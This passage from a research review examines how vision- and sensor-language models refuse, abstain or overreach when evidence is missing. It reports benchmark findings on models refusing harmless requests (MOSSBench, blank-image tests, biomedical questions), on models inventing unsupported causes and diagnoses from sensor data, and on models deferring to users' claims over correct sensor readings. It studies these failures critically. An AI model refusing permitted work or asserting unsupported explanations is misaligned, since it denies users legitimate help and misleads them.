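The two Qwen models got better both at declining when they should and at answering when they can, so they had learned more than a general habit of declining. However, their MMStar scores fell by 4 to 5 points. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, had smaller effects, raising refusal rationality by 1.5 to 6 points and lowering MMStar scores by about 2.

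### Refusals of harmless requests

A model may also decline because a request seems dangerous. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MOSSBench*, collected 300 harmless requests about images that might provoke such a refusal. They divided them equally into three types:

- **Exaggerated risk:** something in the picture looks dangerous but isn't, such as a model dinosaur at a zoo.
- **Negated harm:** the picture shows something harmful in order to oppose it, such as a poster against domestic violence.
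- **Counterintuitive interpretation:** the request has an obvious harmless meaning and an unlikely harmful one. With a picture of a girl holding a parrot, a user asks whether it is safe to "put it in a cage".

These refusals differ from evidence-based ones in cause and remedy. A sharper photograph may help if a sign is too blurry to read, but it would not help with the parrot, which is already clearly visible. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) describes a safety-based refusal of a harmless question as policy spillover rather than recognition of missing evidence. A test that counts only refusals would not distinguish between the two kinds.

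Human graders found that the web version of Claude 3 Opus refused 76% of the harmless requests in MOSSBench, compared with 31% for the version offered to developers. GPT-4o refused 8% or less in both versions. The web services may have added safety filters, so some refusals may come from those filters rather than the model. Models that refused more of the harmful versions of these requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones.

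Some refusals began with a misreading of the image. Li and colleagues examined 30 requests that had triggered refusals and found errors in about 35% of the captions by Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, such as a toy gun described as a real one. Giving the model a correct caption often prevented refusals of the exaggerated-risk type. For the other two types, the models usually still refused after being told both what the picture showed and what the user meant.

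Later studies found that newer models refuse less often, but their refusal rates still vary with the prompt. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-VL refused 15.3% of the MOSSBench requests, and 40.3% when given a safety-oriented system prompt. *CSR-Bench* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also found that as models became safer, they often refused more harmless requests. According to *VSCBench* (2025), methods that improve the balance between safety and unnecessary refusals often make models less helpful.

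In *DUAL-Bench*, Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025) asked 18 models to describe pictures of written instructions, some harmless and some harmful. Seventeen models refused less than 2% of the harmless pictures. The exception, Llama-4-Scout, refused 12.7%, mainly because it tried to follow the written instruction instead of describing it. When the instructions were harmful, refusal rates ranged from 2.8% for GPT-5 to 70.4% for GPT-4.1.

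The high rates for harmful text may overstate over-refusal, since repeating a dangerous instruction may itself do harm. Ren and colleagues prefer a "safe completion", which describes the picture and warns about the text without repeating its dangerous details. The best model did this in 12.9% of cases. The human baseline was graded as both refusing every harmful picture and completing every task safely, so the measures of refusal and safe completion overlap, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge.

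Harmful writing in an image seems to trigger refusals more readily than a harmful scene does. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), nine of ten models refused fewer than 26% of harmless questions paired with harmful images. Refusal rates were 10% to 60% when the image contained harmful writing.

Recent models can still refuse a large share of legitimate questions in some fields. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) found in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* that Claude Fable 5 refused 41.5% of 171 questions about tissue images and 8% of 400 specialist questions about clinical images. On the specialist questions, basic science made up 62.5% of the refusals but 13.6% of the comparison group, so the topic seems to have mattered more than image quality. The model also refused 17.4% of questions in a text-only medical exam. Across the study,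 the service often returned a refusal signal with no text, which suggests an automatic block rather than a judgement about the evidence.

Adding a blank image to a harmless request can trigger a safety refusal. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, sent models harmless text requests on sensitive-sounding topics, with and without a blank white picture. None of the requests needed a picture to answer. Adding it raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate from 12% to 63% and GPT-4o mini's from 12% to 46%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was almost unaffected. On neutral requests, the rate stayed at 2% for both Claude and GPT-4o mini. Telling the models to ignore the picture reduced the increase by only 6 to 12 percentage points in the three models that showed a clear effect.

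Tests that use blank images to check whether models notice missing evidence need to record the reason for each refusal. If a user sends a black frame with a question about an injury, a model may decline because it can't see the injury or because the topic seems risky. The user would know to resend the photograph only if the model gave the first reason.

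## How do sensor-language models handle unfamiliar or incomplete signals?

Descriptions of sensor data are harder to check than descriptions of photographs. A motion recording is a long table of numbers that few people can interpret, and someone who asks why last Tuesday was an inactive day may have no better record of that day than their watch data. Researchers have also tested sensor-language models less thoroughly than vision-language models, so much of the evidence is indirect.

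### Numbers in a prompt or vectors from an encoder

The simplest way to give a language model a signal is to write it in the prompt. Zhang, Qin and Chen (2026), in *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems*, gave models lines such as "tBodyAcc-mean()-X: 0.2801", the average acceleration of the body along one axis. Other systems supply daily summaries, such as hours of sleep. Any language model can accept this text, but models often split a number into several tokens, which obscures its size. Raw readings also use many tokens. Imran and colleagues report that a motion recording needed 2,175 tokens as text but only 194 vectors after LLaSA's encoder compressed it.

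Systems with a trained encoder differ in how they connect the signal to language. LLaSA uses the encoder's vectors in place of visual tokens. SensorLM learned from Fitbit recordings and captions to score matching pairs above mismatched ones, much as CLIP does with photographs. One version of OpenTSLM places signal vectors in the prompt, and the other adds cross-attention layers that let the language model use the signal as it writes each word.

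Most of these encoders expect a fixed set of sensors and a fixed sampling rate, so a recording from another device may not fit. Chen, Pillai and colleagues (2026) designed SLIP to remove this restriction in *Learning Transferable Sensor Models via Language-Informed Pretraining*. SLIP cuts each signal into short pieces and adjusts their length to the recording, so one trained model can read both a heart trace with 500 readings a second and a series with one reading a day. It learned to match signals with captions and to write captions.

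The way a system connects sensor data to its language model can greatly affect accuracy. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned several systems with the same small language model and asked them to identify activities. OpenTSLM's prompt version was right 0.55% of the time, compared with 63.4% for its cross-attention version and 64.4% for SLIP.

### Why a motion trace leaves more open than a photograph

An accelerometer on someone's wrist records only how the wrist accelerates, so stirring a pot, wiping a table and brushing a dog can produce similar traces. Unlike a photograph, the recording doesn't show the room, objects or faces, and the pattern that distinguishes two activities may extend over hundreds of readings. Imran and colleagues describe motion data as continuous, noisy and without the inherent meaning of visual cues.

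Questions about causes leave even more room for unsupported answers. A low daily step count could result from illness, an exam, bad weather or a phone left on a desk. The data may show that recorded activity fell without favouring any of these explanations. A model can therefore describe the signal correctly and still add a cause that the signal does not support.

The numbers may also be wrong. One case in an audit of student sensing data listed 25.67 hours of sleep for a single day and flagged it as unusually poor sleep, so either the label or the value must be wrong. GPT-5-nano described the value as unusual for this student and offered explanations that the data did not establish. A reliable answer would first have questioned the number.

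### LLaSA on new activities and phones

Imran and colleagues tested LLaSA on recordings from ten people using their own iPhones, Samsung phones or Google Pixels. Each person held the phone while performing nine activities for about two minutes each, some on campus and some at home. LLaSA had not been trained on four of the activities: picking up an object, swirling, stretching and riding an elevator.

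The researchers cut the recordings into six-second pieces and created 534 question-and-answer pairs. They evaluated 50 pairs from each of two categories and used GPT-4o to score the answers from 0 to 100.

| Model | Narration | Reliability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaSA-7B | 78.2 | 81.7 | 79.95 |
| Vicuna-13B, reading the numbers as text | 72.0 | 78.0 | 75.0 |

This is encouraging evidence about new people and phones, but little evidence about the four new activities. The scores combine these with familiar activities such as sitting and walking, so LLaSA could have failed on every elevator ride and still scored well. The researchers also asked GPT-4o to allow for the difficulty of real-world data, so the scores are not directly comparable with those from earlier tests.

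The study contrasts generic answers with answers based on the signal. When asked about a walking pattern, GPT-3.5 gave a general reply that did not refer to the recording. LLaSA cited upward acceleration and steady gyroscope readings, and concluded that the person had climbed stairs with control and balance. LLaSA's answer is more useful if it is right, but an answer can cite sensors and still be wrong, as when a poorly tuned version of LLaSA mistook vertical movement for sideways movement.

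The training text may encourage this kind of error. GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions used to train LLaSA and was given the name of the activity along with the sensor readings, so it could describe typical walking instead of what a particular recording showed. Experts reviewed the question-and-answer pairs, but few people can check such details by eye at that scale.

GPT-4o then graded LLaSA's answers using reference answers, the activity label and the position of the sensor. An invented detail typical of walking could easily pass this check. To validate the grading, the researchers compared GPT-4o's scores with those of another language model, DeepSeek-V3, and found close agreement (an intraclass correlation of 0.92), but both models could still miss the same errors. LLaSA also did better than GPT-3.5 in a survey of 21 people, but most of them had no expertise in sensors and some struggled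 to interpret the data.

### New datasets and new people

LLaSA also chose activities from lists of labels. Its F1 averaged 0.80 on four datasets that had contributed to its training text and was 0.65 on SHL, a dataset kept out of that training. The gap may reflect differences in activities and devices as well as unfamiliarity.

A later study, *TRACE-TS* (Rastogi, Kumar and colleagues, August 2026), reported much lower scores for LLaSA-7B, with an average accuracy of 9.35% across seven datasets. On Shoaib, which both studies used, its F1 was 0.18, compared with 0.81 in the original study. Differences in prompts, sensor channels or recording length could have caused this gap. If so, LLaSA works well only when the input closely matches its training format, which would be a serious weakness with unfamiliar devices.

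SLIP provides clearer evidence about new datasets because Chen and colleagues tested the same encoder in two ways. They turned each possible label into a sentence and chose the sentence closest to the signal. They also trained a simple classifier on labelled examples from the new dataset while leaving the encoder unchanged.

| Task | Closest label sentence | Classifier trained on the new dataset |
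|---|---|---|
| Activities (UCI-HAR) | 28% | 86% |
| Activities (WISDM) | 7% | 82% |
| Sleep stages | 35% | 82% |
| Heart conditions | 15% | 71% |
| Stress (WESAD) | 57% | 83% |

The encoder evidently captured much of the information needed to tell the activities apart, since a simple classifier could use it, but it did not reliably link that information to the words for the activities. A language model connected to such an encoder could describe the wrong activity even though its input contained the evidence for the right one. In that case, the remedy would be to improve the training rather than have the model refuse to answer.

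A public dataset that researchers regard as new may have been part of a language model's general training. Harish Haresamudram and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4 could continue excerpts from public activity datasets and that it reproduced blocks of readings from one called Daphnet. This matters most when the model receives the readings as text, the form in which it may have memorised them. However, memorising readings does not guarantee good answers. GPT-4o's F1 on the widely used UCI-HAR dataset was only 0.04 in the tests by Imran and colleagues.

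### Explanations tied to parts of the signal

Rastogi and colleagues designed TRACE-TS to link its explanations to particular parts of a recording. The training works as follows:

1. A conventional classifier learns to recognise activities.
2. Two attribution methods estimate which sensor channels and time periods most influenced its decision.
3. A large language model turns this information into observations, inferences, a summary and an activity, with links from each claim to its support.
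4. A smaller language model learns to produce the same kind of explanation directly from a new recording.

TRACE-TS averaged 84.4% accuracy across seven datasets, compared with 81.1% for the best conventional system and 66.7% for the best earlier system based on a language model. It did less well on USC-HAD, where the test recordings came from people absent from the training data. The main version scored 68.6% there, against 73.1% for the best conventional system, and its F1 was 13 points lower. The exact gap is uncertain because only two people supplied the test recordings, but the model's ability to explain activities did not make it better at recognising them in new people.

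Five experts rated a sample of the explanations from 1 to 5, giving an average of 4.35 for logical coherence and 4.15 for support from the signal. Rastogi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that correctly recognises walking but cites a rhythmic arm movement that the recording doesn't contain. A test of accuracy would miss this spurious addition.

Another experiment shows that accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of explanations. When the researchers trained a version of the model without the attribution information, its accuracy fell by only 3.7 percentage points, but the match between its observations and the reference ones fell from 21.5% to zero. Part of that fall was predictable, because the references were based on the attributions. However, people who did not know which version had written each explanation preferred those from the version trained with attributions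 in 82% of comparisons.

The observations' average match with the references also differed little, at 30.8% when TRACE-TS named the correct activity and 26.3% when it did not. The match between the final summaries fell much further, from 88.7% to 14.8%. Rastogi and colleagues conclude that most errors arise when the model combines its observations. However, the summary may mostly restate the chosen activity, in which case a wrong activity would almost guarantee a mismatch.

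The training method is also limited because the attribution records list the channel, approximate time and importance of each region, but not the shape of the signal there. When the large language model writes "periodic arm acceleration", it may be relying partly on general information about the activity. The smaller model could then learn to repeat the same assumption.

A published example compares several systems on a recording of someone opening a drawer. OpenTSLM gave an unrelated answer, "walking", and supported it with an invented pattern of regular footfalls at a steady pace. TRACE-TS identified the drawer and mentioned a twisting trunk, which a video confirmed. This is only one example, and TRACE-TS had trained on drawer-opening in the same dataset.

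### Answers outside the allowed list

Some answers do not name any of the permitted activities. Imran and colleagues recorded these as "Unclear" but did not publish their frequency. Other figures suggest they may have been common. On UCI-HAR, which has six activities, random guessing would correctly identify about 17% of each activity's examples. GPT-4o identified 3%, so it must have often answered outside the list or consistently confused the activities.

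The single category "Unclear" could include a refusal, a reasonable synonym such as "strolling", or a description of cooking when the person was walking, and these differences matter to a user. SensorLLM, another language-based system, responded to the drawer recording with a list of rising and falling readings. The list may be accurate, but it doesn't answer the question because it names no activity.

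Forcing the model to choose from the list creates the opposite problem. When SLIP chooses the closest label sentence, it always returns a permitted label, even if none describes what the person is doing. A useful test would include an "other activity" option and record separately whether the model used it, refused to answer or invented a label.

### Epistemic overreach

*Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) is the most detailed audit so far of unsupported explanations. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues use the term "epistemic overreach" for an explanation that implies more than the available data can justify. Such an explanation may still be true. For example, a model that attributes a bad night's sleep to exam stress may be right by chance, but sleep data alone can't show that stress was the cause.

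The study used three datasets from American college students, StudentLife, GLOBEM and CollegeExperience. It classed 829 days as anomalous because a student's activity, sleep or mood was at least one standard deviation below that student's recent average. If the daily values followed a normal distribution, about 16% of days would meet this threshold, so many of the anomalous days may have been ordinary variation.

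For each day, the models received a three-day record at three levels of evidence:

- **Core:** activity, sleep and mood, where available.
- **Interaction:** the core data plus signals such as conversations, calls and phone use.
- **Context:** all of this plus academic calendars and, in two datasets, location. StudentLife also had the student's own classes and deadlines.

Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and GPT-5-nano each generated explanations for each of the 829 days at all three levels, once with an open prompt and once with a bounded prompt, for a total of 14,922 explanations. The open prompt asked what might have caused the unusual day and mildly reminded the model to separate observations from interpretations. The bounded prompt told the model to use only the listed evidence, acknowledge missing data and express uncertainty when the evidence was weak.

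Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked each explanation against 16 yes-or-no questions about overreach. The score is the share answered "yes":

$$\text{Overreach score} = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16} x_k$$

Here x_k is 1 if the explanation has problem k and 0 otherwise. A score of 0.25 means the explanation has four of the 16 problems, not that a quarter of its sentences are unsupported. The average score also differs from the share of explanations that overreach.

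The questions cover five kinds of overreach. The ranges below show how often the judge answered "yes" in the three datasets when the models received the open prompt.

| Kind | Example | Share of its questions answered "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Naming a cause that the data do not support | 29.5% to 39.4% |
| Confidence | Presenting speculation as established | 23.2% to 26.3% |
| Diagnosis | Inferring a condition or state of mind | 16.7% to 22.0% |
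| Missing context | Treating missing data as evidence that all was normal | 1.7% to 3.5% |
| Timing | Putting events in the wrong order | Almost none |

The models usually described the days in the right order but then added an unsupported cause, such as stress, fatigue or social withdrawal. They made almost no errors on the four of 16 questions about timing, which lowers the overall error scores. Without those four questions, the average for open prompts on StudentLife would rise from about 0.17 to 0.22.

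The next table gives the average scores for each model, first with the open prompt and then with the bounded one.

| Model | StudentLife | GLOBEM | CollegeExperience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.121 → 0.066 | 0.054 → 0.042 | 0.090 → 0.060 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.170 → 0.148 | 0.155 → 0.127 | 0.137 → 0.128 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.214 → 0.080 | 0.207 → 0.080 | 0.200 → 0.082 |

The bounded prompt reduced GPT-5-nano's score by about 60%, but Qwen's by only 6% to 18%. It reduced unsupported causes and diagnoses more consistently than it reduced overconfidence. Sometimes it changed the wording more than the substance. When asked to explain a day with little activity and almost 14 hours of sleep, Llama wrote that it could not determine the reason conclusively but added interpretations that went beyond the data. The judge found five of the 16 problems.

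### Why more evidence did not reliably help

The open-prompt score, averaged over the three models, was nearly the same on StudentLife with core data (0.170), interaction data (0.167) and context (0.168). It fell from 0.164 with core data to 0.125 with context on GLOBEM, and from 0.165 to 0.102 on CollegeExperience.

Zhu and colleagues explain that additional data can support a plausible story without establishing a cause. If a student's calendar shows a deadline, for example, a model can connect it to a bad night's sleep. The deadline makes stress more plausible, but the record doesn't show that the student was stressed or that stress disturbed their sleep. A record of what the student did before other deadlines would be more relevant than another sensor channel from the same day.

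They also suggest that StudentLife had the highest scores because its detailed academic records prompt such stories. The results by evidence level do not fit this explanation well. When the models had only core data and no academic records, the three datasets had nearly equal scores. Adding context left the StudentLife score unchanged, while the other two fell.

Most of that fall came from Llama, whose score dropped from 0.123 to 0.016 on GLOBEM and from 0.131 to 0.016 on CollegeExperience. GPT-5-nano's score rose slightly on all three datasets, for example from 0.193 to 0.215 on GLOBEM. The benefit of more evidence therefore depended mainly on the model.

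Llama's very low scores don't necessarily mean that it gave good explanations. A response that only lists the readings cannot overreach, and one of Llama's zero-score responses did little more than that. The audit did not measure usefulness, so a model could improve its score with the kind of generic filler that often ends long captions, which would not help explain someone's sleep.

To validate the scoring, two of the researchers independently assessed 100 explanations. They agreed 75% of the time on whether an explanation contained any overreach, and their scores differed by 0.091 on average, which is larger than many of the differences between models and prompts. Random disagreements should mostly cancel out over thousands of explanations, but a systematic bias in the judge, Claude, would not. The published validation does not compare the researchers' scores with Claude's.

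Suggesting a cause may not always be a failure, either. The open prompt asked what might have caused the unusual day, and a doctor might reasonably respond with a list of possibilities. Zhu and colleagues argue that phrases such as "may suggest stress" can still overreach if nothing in the data points to stress. Their view is persuasive when a model singles out one cause, because the reader will probably assume that the data favour it, but less so when the model lists several and explains that the data cannot distinguish between them.

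### When the user contradicts the sensor

Also in May 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when a sensor reading and a user's statement disagree, for instance when the motion data indicate walking but the user writes that they are sitting at a desk. They call it "authority inversion" when a model systematically follows the user even though the sensor is right.

The researchers created 252 conflicts, of which 144 used motion readings, 48 smart-home logs and 60 health summaries. The logs included room names, and the summaries included labels and personal baselines, such as a resting heart rate of 95 beats per minute against a usual 65. They generated the sensor data from known patterns, so the correct answer was always clear. Four open models had to choose from four answers, one supported by the sensor, one by the user and two by neither.

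The table gives the percentages of answers that followed the sensor, the user and neither, in that order. The motion column covers the larger of two sets of motion conflicts, which had almost identical results.

| Model | Motion readings | Smart-home logs | Health summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0 / 100 / 0 | 10 / 90 / 0 | 55 / 15 / 30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 / 90 / 9 | 10 / 83 / 6 | 5 / 12 / 83 |
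| GLM-4-9B | 0 / 100 / 0 | 8 / 92 / 0 | 25 / 0 / 75 |
| Qwen3-35B | 0 / 99 / 1 | 37.5 / 62.5 / 0 | 52 / 10 / 38 |

The models almost always followed the user when given motion readings, but seldom did when given health summaries. With the summaries, Llama and GLM mostly chose an answer that neither the user nor the sensor data supported. The labels and baselines in the summaries may have reduced the user's influence without enabling these two models to interpret the data.

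### How much the readings affected the answer

To explain the results, Zhang and colleagues compared each model's internal state just before its answer with and without the added information. Only some of the change can affect the choice between the four answers. The rest may represent other things, such as the topic or the format of the text. Their Context Integration Ratio measures the relevant share:

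$$\text{CIR} = \frac{\lVert \Pi\,\delta \rVert}{\lVert \delta \rVert}$$

δ is the change in the state, leaving out the part that only makes it larger or smaller. Π keeps only the part of δ that lies in the directions that determine the scores of the four answers. A ratio of 1 means that the whole change could affect the answer, and 0 means that none of it could.

Even a random change would have a ratio slightly above zero, about √(4/(d − 1)) for a state with d dimensions and four answers. The last column below gives this value for each model.

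| Model | Motion readings | User's claim | Random change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.027 | 0.067 | 0.031 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.057 | 0.165 | 0.040 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.071 | 0.118 | 0.031 |
| Qwen3-35B | 0.080 | 0.128 | 0.044 |

User claims had a higher ratio than motion readings in every model. The ratio for motion readings was close to the random level only in Llama, although Zhang and colleagues describe the readings as close to that level overall. In the other three models, it was about 1.4 to 2.3 times the random level. The readings therefore had some effect on the scores, though not necessarily in favour of the right answer, since the ratio measures only how much of a change is relevant.

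Two of the models could barely interpret the sensor data even when no user made a claim about it. They chose the right answer only 28.6% and 40.5% of the time across all the types of data, compared with 25% for random guessing. This also supports the explanation that models sided with users because they had little basis for relying on the sensors. The paper's phrase "trusting users over sensors" probably makes that choice sound more deliberate than it was.

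Removing the effect of the user's claim from the model's internal state did not recover the right answer either. Accuracy on motion conflicts rose from almost zero to an average of 22%, slightly below chance. Zhang and colleagues also tried steering that weakens the claim's influence in selected layers. This raised accuracy on these conflicts to 22–27.5%, again close to chance, but lowered it when there was no conflict.

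They consider another experiment their strongest evidence. Pushing the model's internal state towards the correct answer changed 80.2% of 802 wrong answers into right ones, while random pushes corrected none. This confirms that the directions they found control the answer. But they chose each direction using the known correct answer, so the push would probably have worked whatever had caused the original error.

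A tendency to agree with users may contribute to the effect, but it is not necessary. The version of Llama tested had not been trained to follow instructions or please users, yet it still followed the claim in 90% of the motion conflicts.

### Sensors can be wrong too

However, it may be sensible for a model to follow the user's account over the sensor signal. Sensors can drift, lose contact with the skin or be worn by someone else, and people usually know whether they are sitting down. For pain, tiredness or mood, the user's own report is often the best evidence available.

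Zhang and colleagues accept this for real devices, but reply that every sensor record in their test was correct, and that a model weighing the reliability of its sources should not change its preference just because the data are easier to read. The second point is reasonable, but the health summaries differed in both format and the questions they covered, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format. The models' low accuracy when the user made no claim is better evidence that they had trouble reading the data.

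The objection does affect what counts as a good response. If a watch indicates walking and its owner reports sitting, a careful assistant would point out the disagreement and perhaps ask whether the owner is wearing the watch. The four-answer format did not allow this. A high rate of agreement with the sensor would be desirable only if the system had good reason to think the sensor was more reliable for that question.

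### What nobody has tested directly

Chen and colleagues write that careful analyses of hallucination and faithfulness "remain largely absent" for text generated from sensor data. Each study above covers part of the problem. Imran and colleagues used new people, phones and activities but combined the results. Rastogi and colleagues separated the training and test participants in USC-HAD but used a fixed list of activities. Zhu and colleagues examined free text in detail, but their models received text summaries, and the audit did not compare familiar with unfamiliar data.

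None of these papers reports how often a sensor-language model produces unrelated content, spurious additions, generic filler or refusals as its input becomes less familiar, or what it writes when a recording is flat, only noise or missing. Models that invent diagnoses for missing medical images might do the same for missing heart recordings, but this is an untested guess.

Errors on other kinds of signal give some reason for concern about sensor-language models. Qwen2-Audio made errors about sounds in tests by Allouche and Keshet, and two models reported stock body temperatures for thermal images in *ThermEval*. These models have different encoders and training data, so their error rates can't be applied to motion or sleep recordings.

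Researchers could test a model directly by starting with recordings it describes well and changing one thing at a time. They could move the sensor from the wrist to the ankle, use a new device, remove a channel, introduce an activity absent from training, or replace the signal with a flat line. The model should refuse to name an activity for the flat line, but not for a clear recording of walking from a new watch.

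## Can a system tell that it should not trust its answer?

A system that should describe a clear recording but decline to interpret a flat line needs a measurable signal that separates the two. Researchers have tried four kinds of signal, each of which produces a number. The system answers or abstains depending on whether that number is above or below a threshold.

| Signal | What the system measures | When it abstains |
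|---|---|---|
| Text probability | How probable the model rated the words it wrote | The probability is low |
| Disagreement | How much the model's answers differ when it responds several times | The answers vary widely |
| Internal evidence | Activations or attention while the model writes | The evidence conflicts or is thin |
| Retrieved examples | Similarity to stored, labelled examples, and agreement among their labels | The matches are distant or their labels differ |

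These signals are indirect measures of truth, so they help only if wrong answers tend to have lower probabilities, more disagreement or weaker evidence than right ones. Most studies report this tendency as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad case gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen good one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

### Low caption probability

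*A Baseline for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples in Image Captioning* (Shalev, Shalev and Keshet, 2022) tested the simplest signal, the sum of the log probabilities of the caption's words, on six captioning models that predate today's multimodal systems.

The table shows how well the score separated ordinary COCO photographs from eight kinds of unfamiliar image. ORT is a transformer, and Top-Down is an older design. The last column gives results for an image classifier that used the probability of its top category.

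| Unfamiliar images | ORT | Top-Down | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.985 | 0.965 | 0.899 |
| Cartoon portraits | 0.986 | 0.980 | 0.912 |
| Heavy JPEG compression | 0.931 | 0.961 | 0.822 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 0.924 | 0.911 | 0.891 |
| Photographs turned into cartoons | 0.836 | 0.803 | 0.852 |
| Artificial snow | 0.829 | 0.778 | 0.712 |
| Unknown objects in a scene | 0.769 | 0.736 | 0.641 |
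| Unknown objects, cropped | 0.767 | 0.759 | 0.702 |

The score was least reliable for unknown objects, which users are much more likely to photograph than random noise.

Heavy compression cut the CIDEr score of Top-Down's captions from 1.16 to 0.09, close to the 0.06 for randomly chosen words. A threshold that rejected 80% of these images also rejected about 3% of ordinary ones. If 1% of 10,000 uploads were this badly compressed, the system would reject 80 damaged images and about 297 ordinary ones, so nearly four in five rejections would be mistakes.

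The models assigned lower probabilities to nouns, verbs and adjectives when the image was unfamiliar, but not to words such as "the" and "in". Generic filler may therefore escape detection, since it contains few specific words. Spurious additions may also escape detection if the language prior makes them likely, as when a model calls a green banana yellow.

The signal also depends on how the system chooses words. Top-Down's AUROC for compressed images was 0.961 with beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial captions. It fell to 0.657 when the system sampled each word from the ten most probable options, because sampling sometimes picks improbable words for familiar images too.

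### Permission to answer "unknown"

A model can also make the decision itself, if the prompt allows it to abstain. Wang and Nalisnick (2026), in *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?*, tested this on two tasks that researchers have long used for image classifiers. The detailed figures come from the 2025 version, *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*

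In anomaly detection, some inputs belong to none of the permitted categories. In one test, six models had to sort 3,000 everyday photographs into ten categories, such as "cat" and "truck", and answer "unknown" for the 1,200 that fitted none of them. Another test used 1,000 heart traces (ECGs), which the models had to call normal or abnormal, and 500 random line drawings. The rejection rates below for valid inputs were calculated from the published precision and recall.

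| Model | Photographs: anomalies rejected | Photographs: valid ones rejected | Line drawings rejected | Valid ECGs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 72% | 0.4% | 31% | 7% |
| Qwen2 7B | 76% | 2% | 99% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 78% | 0.4% | 100% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 97% | 1% | 97% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 99% | 2% | 100% | 76% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97% | 2% | 100% | 89% |

Allowing models to abstain worked well for everyday photographs, especially with the newer and larger models. With ECGs, GPT-4o-mini and the largest Qwen model rejected all the drawings but also most of the real traces. Some rejections of real traces may be reasonable, because the prompt allowed "unknown" for any signal the model could not classify. Wang and Nalisnick do not report how often the models classified the accepted traces correctly, so Qwen2 7B's near-perfect result shows that it can distinguish ECG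 traces from drawings, but not that it can interpret the traces.

The older models needed to write something before they could abstain reliably. Qwen2 rejected 22% of the anomalous photographs when it had to give only a category, 76% when it reasoned step by step, and 92% when it captioned the image first. GPT-4o-mini rejected about 97% in all three cases.

In the other task, Wang and Nalisnick made images ambiguous by adding noise, blur and other damage to 1,000 photographs that belonged to the permitted categories. When the models had no explicit permission to abstain, their accuracy fell as the damage increased, although some larger models still rejected very noisy images. With permission, the models rejected more images as the damage increased, and their accuracy on the rest was much higher, in some cases almost perfect. This higher accuracy is a gain in reliability, but it doesn't measure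 how many of the rejected images the models could have classified correctly.

### Caption diversity and the galaxy problem

An answer of "unknown" does not indicate how uncertain the model was. To get a graded score, Wang and Nalisnick asked each model for 20 captions of the same image, using random sampling. A separate program turned each caption into a vector eᵢ that represents its meaning. With n captions, the diversity score is one minus their average similarity:

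$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i, e_j)$$

The diversity score rose with the damage to the photographs and was higher for images the models rejected than for those they classified. Calculating it doesn't require correct labels, so a developer could use it to predict whether a model will abstain sensibly on a new kind of image.

The method correctly predicted a failure on galaxy images. Wang and Nalisnick used 5,000 telescope images from Galaxy Zoo, where volunteers classify galaxies by shape, and measured ambiguity by how much the volunteers disagreed. As disagreement rose, the models' accuracy fell, and letting them abstain barely helped. Caption diversity and the models' confidence, measured from repeated answers, both stayed flat as disagreement rose.

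Part of the fall in accuracy may come from the labels. In the most ambiguous group, fewer than half of the volunteers' votes were for the label counted as correct, so even an expert would often have been marked wrong. The flat diversity is stronger evidence of a problem, because it does not depend on which label is correct. Wang and Nalisnick attribute it to a lack of specialist knowledge, since a model that cannot recognise spiral arms will not vary its captions according to whether they are visible.

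*Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) reports a similar pattern for medical questions. Across eight methods and 12 models, uncertainty estimates were worst where accuracy was lowest. When the researchers hid the correct option in multiple-choice questions, accuracy collapsed but the uncertainty scores barely changed.

### Why consistent errors defeat disagreement measures

Repeated answers reveal how widely a model's outputs are spread, but not whether they are centred on the truth. A common measure, semantic entropy, groups answers by meaning and calculates

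$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

where p_c is the share of answers in group c. Suppose a thermal image shows a hand at 31°C. One model answers "37°C" ten times out of ten, a stock answer like those in *ThermEval*. Its entropy is zero. Another model answers "31°C" six times and "32°C" four times, for an entropy of 0.67. A system that abstains when entropy is above 0.5 would accept the stock answer and reject the better model's.

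More samples don't solve this problem, because they only measure the same spread more precisely. Asking a second model may not help either if both learned the same associations from similar training data.

The image encoder can also produce false agreement between answers. In *Visual Semantic Entropy*, Huy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that overconfident image vectors suppress variation in the answers, so semantic entropy underestimates the uncertainty of ambiguous images. Rewording the question produces more variation, but much of it comes from the wording, so they keep the question fixed, make small changes to the image and measure how much the answers differ in meaning. This worked better than earlier methods on five benchmarks. It should help when a small change to the image can change how the model interprets it, but a model that answers "37°C" to every image would still appear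 certain.

### Separating conflict from lack of evidence

Internal measures are designed to detect uncertainty that the wording of an answer may hide. The Prelim Attention Score, for example, measures how much attention the model gives to its own earlier words. *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead examines the evidence for and against each candidate word.

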